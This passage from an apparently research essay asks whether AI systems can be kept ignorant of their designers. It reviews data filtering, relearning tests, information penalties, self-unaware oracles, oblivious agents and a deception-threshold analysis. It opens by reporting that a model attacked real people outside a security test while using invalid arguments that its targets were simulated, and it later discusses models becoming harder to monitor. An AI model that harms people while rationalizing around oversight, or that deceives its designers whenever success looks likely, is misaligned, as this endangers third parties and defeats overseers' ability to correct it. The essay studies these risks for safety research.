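A model's beliefs about the source of its task can also be badly wrong. During a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

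This second finding is a reason for caution about all evidence from written reasoning. A model may write that its task is a test because it has inferred this and is acting on it, or because the claim excuses something it was going to do anyway. Only an experiment that changes the belief, like the one with opposite preferences, can show whether the belief affects the behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that invalid justifications could also make models harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

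### What the models already knew

Language models can represent the parties behind their tasks, and training on graded tasks can make them more responsive to one of those parties. But every model in these experiments had first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including text about teachers, examiners and employers, and about reinforcement learning, benchmarks and AI companies. For example, o3 called the source of a test "Redwood", a name it would not have learned from any amount of practice on programming problems.

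The documents in the experiment with opposite preferences also state in plain English what the grader rewards, so the model doesn't have to infer a goal from the tasks it receives. This falls short of the criterion for a designer model, which requires the system to use limited evidence about goals and beliefs to predict choices in new situations. Belief transfer comes closer. Nobody had told the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership what the leadership thought of the fictional EU law. It inferred an answer from what it knew about companies and regulations, though that knowledge also came from text.

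Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has strong reason to represent the user, the grader and the developer, because they talk to it, score it and train it. This is plausible for a system that already has concepts of people and organizations, since the comparison of description lengths suggested that it needs only a little extra information to apply them to whoever set its tasks. A restricted system would have to build those concepts from the tasks themselves. If its grader only compares grids cell by cell, the system could get a perfect score without representing the grader or the person who wrote it.

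The o3 results show that graded practice can strengthen attention to the grader without anyone intending it, but not where the concept of a grader came from, because the earliest checkpoint already had it. To find out whether tasks alone can produce that concept, researchers would need to start with a system that has never read about people. They could not use documents to change its beliefs, because it could not read them.

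## Whether a restricted system can be kept from modeling its designers

A system that has never read about people may still learn about them as developers train it further and put it to use. The restriction is *stable* if the system still has no designer model after more training, added capacity, new tasks and feedback from its use. A system can model its designers to a greater or lesser degree, so a claim of stability should state amounts. For example, developers might claim that a version with ten times as many parameters, after another billion tasks, still can't predict how its designers would respond to a smaller budget.

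Limited capacity can keep a system from forming a model of its designers, but this protection disappears as developers scale the system up. Such a model also may not improve the system's performance, as long as the task probabilities stay fixed and the system's outputs don't affect later tasks. Developers who want a more useful system will often have to give up these conditions too, so most proposals try to limit what the system can learn about people.

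### Tasks that a program generates

If a program generates the tasks, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, the designer no longer makes the many small choices that go into handmade puzzles, but still chooses the program and its settings. Suppose a maze generator has ten settings with eight options each, and the learner knows how the generator works. The designer affects the mazes only through the settings, so the mazes can reveal at most 30 bits of information about the designer, however many there are. That could be enough to identify the designer's goal, since singling out one of 1,024 possible goals takes only 10 bits. But the learner would first have to understand how each goal affects the settings, and it sees only one set of settings, with no others to compare it with.

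If the designer looks at the results and changes the settings 1,000 times, the limit rises to 30,000 bits, and the mazes also show how the designer responds to results. Developers can avoid this by fixing the schedule in advance or by letting a program such as PAIRED choose the mazes. But they would then have to leave the generator unchanged even when the system did badly, which is hard to reconcile with making the system more capable.

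### How well filtered knowledge stays out

In domains that require text, developers can remove documents about a forbidden subject before training. The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 removed documents about biology and medicine, so we can apply their results to a system's model of its designers only by analogy.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of the documents. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

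Removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both gaps grew with model size, which is an encouraging sign that a restriction will survive an increase in capacity.

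However, a filtered model can learn the missing material from a small amount of text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how many tokens of medical articles a filtered model needs before it predicts such articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the number in its original training, while a model one-ninth the size needed 130,000. The larger model was therefore no better protected against later exposure.

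Predicting medical text is easier than answering expert questions about weapons, which probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of O'Brien and colleagues. The easier test may be the relevant one for whether a system can model its designers, since even a rough idea that somebody chose the tasks for a purpose would weaken the restriction.

Glarou and Jaggi made relearning about 20 times slower by adding active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. To suppress knowledge of designers this way, developers would need a collection of text about designers and would have to run it through the system they want to keep ignorant of them.

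Filtering also doesn't prevent a system from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the filtered-out biology when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. A restricted system could similarly learn about its designers from a manual or an error message in its input.

A filtered model may be able to detect that something is missing. Rathi and Radford found that a simple readout of a model's internal activity could separate medical words from other words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. They suggest that the models distinguish material they have trained on from material they haven't. In one version of their method, a marker replaces every removed token. A model trained on sentences with these markers has evidence that something selected its data, though a mechanical filter would explain the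 markers as well as a purpose would.

Documents that are harmless individually can also reveal hidden information when combined. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which language models inferred a hidden value from evidence scattered across their training data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from occasional phrases in English documents. They warn that very capable models might learn a forbidden subject from the few examples a filter misses. Their own labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained, and labelers with that advantage will be harder to find for the most advanced systems.

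O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on such knowledge. A system's model of its designer probably includes both kinds of content. A benchmark's rules may appear in only a few documents, but almost any writing about people shows them choosing actions to achieve their goals.

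A model trained only on historical text may know nothing about its designers and still be able to model them. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They restricted the example answers used in instruction training to the vocabulary of historical sources, to keep later knowledge from leaking in, and built a benchmark of 2,344 events to check that the model keeps to its cutoff. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how surprising later events are to a model trained on text from before 1931. If nothing leaks, neither model knows anything about AI companies. But both were presumably trained on text about teachers and examiners, so they could model a designer as soon as someone described one.

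Training a model on examples of well-behaved AI may improve its behavior more than keeping it ignorant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from a model's training text but kept basic facts about AI. When asked how an AI assistant would act in various dilemmas, the filtered model picked the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered one. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well, without removing anything, lowered the rate to 9%. These figures don't show how much the models knew about their own training.

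False information is not an easy substitute either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately incorrect biology, the models often scored higher on tests of real biology. The researchers suspect that the fake documents familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess the answers.

### What answers reveal about the people who give them

Some alignment researchers have considered hiding information from AI systems to get honest answers, but rejected the idea. A system trained on people's answers may learn to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say. Prediction may be easier to learn if the system has a lot of information about people. Developers might therefore hide facts about people, or details of the training process, in the hope that the system will learn to answer honestly instead.

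A system with no information about people would have no model of them to reuse for predicting their answers. But every artifact reveals something about how its makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. This information can help a system that predicts people's answers, but may be of little use to one that answers honestly. Training could then produce a system somewhere between the two. A moderate amount of this information may be harmless, but it is unclear how much is too much.

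The training answers can also reveal information about the people who give them. Suppose a system controls a chemical plant, and operators tell it during training whether a tank is full. The operators read a gauge that sometimes sticks, while the system tracks the real level with its own sensors. If it assumes that the answers match whatever the operators are reporting, gauge or level, 98% of the time, each answer that matches the stuck gauge instead of the level favors "they report the gauge" over "they report the level" by 49 to 1. Two such answers bring the odds to about 2,400 to 1. The system has then learned what the operators can see, without being given any text about people. This is part of a designer model because it describes the operators' beliefs, though it may include nothing about their goals. Hiding facts about people can't prevent this, because the system needs the answers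 for its training.

A broader objection is that a fixed secret is weak protection against a learner that keeps improving. Suppose a fact about the designer takes 20 bits to state, and each task carries a thousandth of a bit about it. A perfect learner needs at least 20,000 tasks to infer the fact, while a learner that can use only 1% of the information needs at least 2 million. If developers find that their current system hasn't inferred the fact after a million tasks, they can't conclude that its successor won't.

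Cryptographers face the same problem. They assume an attacker knows the method and rely on a secret key that is too hard to compute. Developers could try something similar by including other AI systems in training, so it becomes harder to predict as the learner improves. The researchers who make this case would still prefer methods that work even if the system understands people and its own training. They concede that hiding information blocks some of the ways they worry a system could come to answer dishonestly, and they might reconsider it if all other methods failed.

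### Penalizing information about people

If information leaks in, developers could penalize the system for keeping it. They would add a term to the usual loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × I(state; X)

I(state; X) is the mutual information between the system's internal state and the forbidden fact X, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a second network tests for X by predicting it from the state, and training changes the system until these predictions fail.

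Developers can check whether a learner's state contains a fact about its designer if they control that fact. Suppose they flip a coin before each of many training runs to decide whether the designer will test the learner or encourage it. Someone who doesn't know the results then tries to identify the designer's aim from the learner's state. If they are right 75% of the time, the state contains at least 0.19 bits of information about that aim.

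Developers can't do the same with what people are like, because they can't repeat the training in worlds where people are different. They could train the tester to answer questions about people, but then it may answer using information it already has. Suppose one tester can see the system's state, another can't, and both answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. The system might contain no information about people, or all the information the testers already had.

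Using a tester with little information about people is also difficult, because it needs examples of correct answers to learn what to detect. With enough examples, it can learn the answers without using the system's state. If developers limit the tester's training or computing power to prevent this, the system may hold the information in a form the tester can't decode, and the penalty then favors this system as much as one that lacks the information.

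A relearning test partly avoids this problem. Developers teach a copy of the system some of the forbidden material and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly a similar system that never had access to the material does. Unusually fast learning suggests that the copy already had some of the knowledge, even if nobody could read it from the internal state. The test still requires someone to have the forbidden material, and the copy has learned some of it by the end.

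Mutual information is also too broad a measure. A system that models gravity and friction has some information about how people walk, but nobody would say it models people. Developers want to penalize only the information about people that goes beyond such background knowledge. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of that extra information, partly because human nature is a fixed fact and standard information theory describes things that could have turned out differently.

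### A system with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes letting a system learn about people but not about its own existence. The system would learn to predict missing pieces of data, such as words in text from the internet. It might read about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. To look for a cancer treatment, its operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then test that treatment.

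This system could know a great deal about its designers and even predict which questions they will ask the computer in Mexico, so it could have a designer model by the criterion used here. But it would not connect those people to its own outputs. According to the proposal, this should rule out manipulation and self-preservation, because a system can't protect something that isn't in its world model.

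A critic objected that such systems would model themselves anyway, because a predictor that affects the world can make better predictions by accounting for its effects. Suppose a system publishes a yes-or-no forecast every morning, and half the forecasts are "yes". People act on the forecasts, so the event happens 80% of the time after a "yes" and 20% after a "no". In the evening, the system has to predict whether the event happened. Without using its own forecast, it can do no better than assign a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. Using the forecast lowers its expected loss to 0.72 bits. News reports that refer to the system as "the oracle in Mexico" could provide the same information, but until they arrive the system can get it only from its own output.

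This advantage exists only if the system trains on data that its outputs have affected. One commenter suggested removing such data but doubted that anyone could do so thoroughly. The commenter had worked at a company that anonymized customer data well enough to meet the European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people on average.

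The proposal would instead leave the effects in the data and keep knowledge of the system's own operations out of its model of the world. Programmers might label some variables as knowledge of the world and others as self-knowledge, and prevent the two from mixing. This is conceivable in ordinary software, but in a neural network, training determines what the internal numbers represent, so programmers may have nothing to label.

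The disagreement narrowed during the discussion. The proposal had used Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that searches through all computable predictors, as a clear example of self-unawareness. According to a later correction, the search has no concept of itself, but the predictor it selects might. The critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of goal-directed AI, but thought nobody knew how to build one or recognize one in advance.

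Current language models offer some evidence for the objection. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) distinguishes five levels of situational awareness, and notes that leading models reliably recognize themselves as AI and have begun to distinguish tests from real use. The next level, understanding one's own training, rewards and design constraints, is the closest to a model of the designers. But these models were trained on text about AI, so their self-knowledge doesn't show that prediction alone would produce such knowledge.

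### Whether ignorance is worth its cost

Supporters of restricted systems argue mainly that such systems would be easier to oversee. An overseer with good inspection tools might be able to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. It would be much harder to tell an honest attempt to help people from manipulation, because both draw on the same knowledge. Overseers would therefore have a better chance of detecting violations if all models of people were forbidden than if only manipulation were.

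Skeptics agree that modeling people is uncomfortably close to manipulating them, but think that a system's task largely determines how much it learns about people, however it is trained. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does valuable scientific work with little information about people. In discussion, the skeptics conceded that feedback also matters. Checking a physics answer takes little human judgment, but grading the reasoning behind it gives the system information about how people think. With invented numbers, such grading might multiply the information about people by ten in physics but add only 1% in marketing, where the task already contains a lot of it.

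The main drawback is reduced capability. A system that can't learn reasoning from people has to discover it some other way, perhaps through a search on the scale of evolution. Skeptics think this is so difficult that the usual approach, which uses human feedback, is more than a hundred times as likely to work. Supporters don't expect restricted systems to succeed either, but they want more research because the risks are different. A large search might produce reasoning that nobody understands, while a system that learns from people might manipulate them without anyone noticing. Having explored both approaches will help if one of these dangers proves manageable.

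The system would also have to do something important enough to justify the effort. Supporters suggest that it could solve technical problems that unlimited computing power could solve by brute force, or invent things such as better brain scanners. Skeptics doubt that a technical advance would be enough, because other developers could still build dangerous AI.

Neither side expects the restriction to work indefinitely. Skeptics think a restricted system somewhat more intelligent than people would be relatively safe, because it would know too little about people to deceive them. They worry more about a far more intelligent one. If it had goals, it would probably benefit from more resources, so it would have reason to study the outside world and the people in it, and it might learn about them very quickly. Supporters answer that they would use such a system only for a limited time.

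A system might also become dangerous without learning anything specific about humans. If it understood agents in general, it could act against whoever was running it. Supporters would therefore prefer to exclude reasoning about agents as well, but they don't know whether powerful problem-solving is possible without it.

Together, these arguments suggest that the restriction may hold up to some level of capability, and that it is worth having only if that level is enough for the job. Nobody has yet shown what that level is for any important task.

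### Designs that allow a designer model

Other proposals let the system understand its designers and try to control what it does with this knowledge. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, describes *oblivious agents*, which can't examine the function that scores their actions. They can ask for the score of a possible outcome, but they forget it once they have chosen an action. They also lose points for learning about the function:

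total score = hidden score − penalty for knowing the hidden function

If the designers dislike what an agent does, they will correct it, and the correction reveals something about the hidden function. To avoid the penalty, the agent tries to work out what the designers want and do it, so an oblivious agent needs a model of its designers. Garcia argues that such agents become better aligned as they grow more intelligent, because they understand their designers better.

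We can check this argument with the paper's own condition for deception. Let G be the extra hidden score that the agent would get by deceiving its designers, P the probability that the deception succeeds, and k the penalty if it fails. If getting caught costs the agent nothing else, it will deceive its designers when

G > (1 − P) × k

To deter deception, k must therefore be at least G / (1 − P). If G is 10, the minimum is 20 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 100 for one that succeeds 90% of the time and 1,000 for one that succeeds 99% of the time. Garcia is right that some penalty is large enough whenever P is below 1. But the designers have to set the penalty before they know how good at deception the agent will become. With a penalty of 500, the agent will start to deceive them once P exceeds 98%. Understanding people better is supposed to keep the agent aligned, but it also raises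 P, so the argument doesn't show that alignment improves with intelligence.

The penalty may also discourage the agent from learning what its designers want. Designers normally choose a scoring function to serve their intentions, so the intentions are evidence about the function. An agent that loses points for such evidence has a reason to avoid it. Garcia simply assumes that the agent can infer the intentions, and acknowledges that the agent might also try to change what the designers want. Garcia reports no experiments, considering existing agents too poor at understanding other minds for a meaningful test.

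LawZero, a research organization, is building a system meant to understand people without having preferences about what happens. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two main parts: a *generator* that proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an *estimator* that estimates their probability. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, but it can act only with the estimator's approval, so the design's safety depends mainly on the estimator's neutrality.

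The training data attribute claims to their sources. Instead of "the tank is full", the system might read that an operator said at noon that the tank was full, and it would have to infer whether that was true. In the chemical plant, this would help it distinguish the gauge reading from the actual level. It would also teach the system a lot about the operators, since every false statement is evidence about the person who made it. The problem could return if people decide which statements the system should treat as established facts, because some of those statements would be based on readings from stuck gauges.

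Fornasiere and colleagues want to keep preferences out of the estimator, so they want a training signal that never depends on the consequences of its predictions. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning and requires care with forecasts that influence events. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40% if the system publishes a forecast below one half, and 95% otherwise. Forecasts of 40% and 95% would both be accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.97 bits for the first and only 0.29 for the second. A system trained on how its published forecasts turn out could therefore learn to predict the bank run and thereby cause it.

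The proposed solution is to ask during training only how likely the event would be if the system gave a certain forecast. The system can then report that a forecast of 40% would lead to a 40% chance and a forecast of 95% to a 95% chance, and it gains nothing from either outcome. If several forecasts are consistent, it could publish the one that commits least about the future, here 40%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem.

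The Scientist AI's developers have to keep it from acquiring preferences during training, rather than keep it from modeling them. They can start with a random network, which has no coherent goals, and aim for a disinterested predictor, but goals could still form in between. This approach seems more compatible with a useful system than keeping the system ignorant of its designers, since it can learn from human knowledge. LawZero is still building the Scientist AI, so there is little evidence yet that the approach works.

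### When the restriction should hold

A system is most plausibly ignorant of its designers when it has a fixed set of generated tasks, exact automatic grading and no effect on its later training. The table lists these conditions separately because a system may meet only some of them. Even if a system passed every test, the restriction might not be stable, because each test covers only the changes that somebody thought to try.

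| What matters | The restriction should hold if | It is likely to fail if | Test that would detect failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | A fixed program generates them | People keep revising them in response to results | See whether the system predicts the next revision better than a table of past revisions does |
| Grading | A program checks answers exactly | People judge the answers or the reasoning | Set problems where the truth differs from what the judges can see, and check which one the answers follow |
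| Training data | They contain no text by or about people | Developers remove only some subjects from ordinary text | Teach a copy a little about its designers and compare its progress with that of a system without access to the original data |
| Inputs during use | They contain only problems in a fixed format | Users can add documents or messages | Include limited evidence of a designer's new aim and see whether the system predicts the right change in tasks |
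| Capacity and training | Larger and longer-trained versions still can't predict designers' choices | These predictions improve with size or training | Repeat the other tests at several sizes and stages of training |
| New tasks | They stay within a domain that has no agents | They require reasoning about what agents want | Check whether practice on these tasks improves predictions of the designers' choices |
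| Feedback from use | Outputs never affect later tasks or data | The system trains on the effects of its own outputs | Check whether it predicts the effects of its own outputs before any report of them appears in its data |
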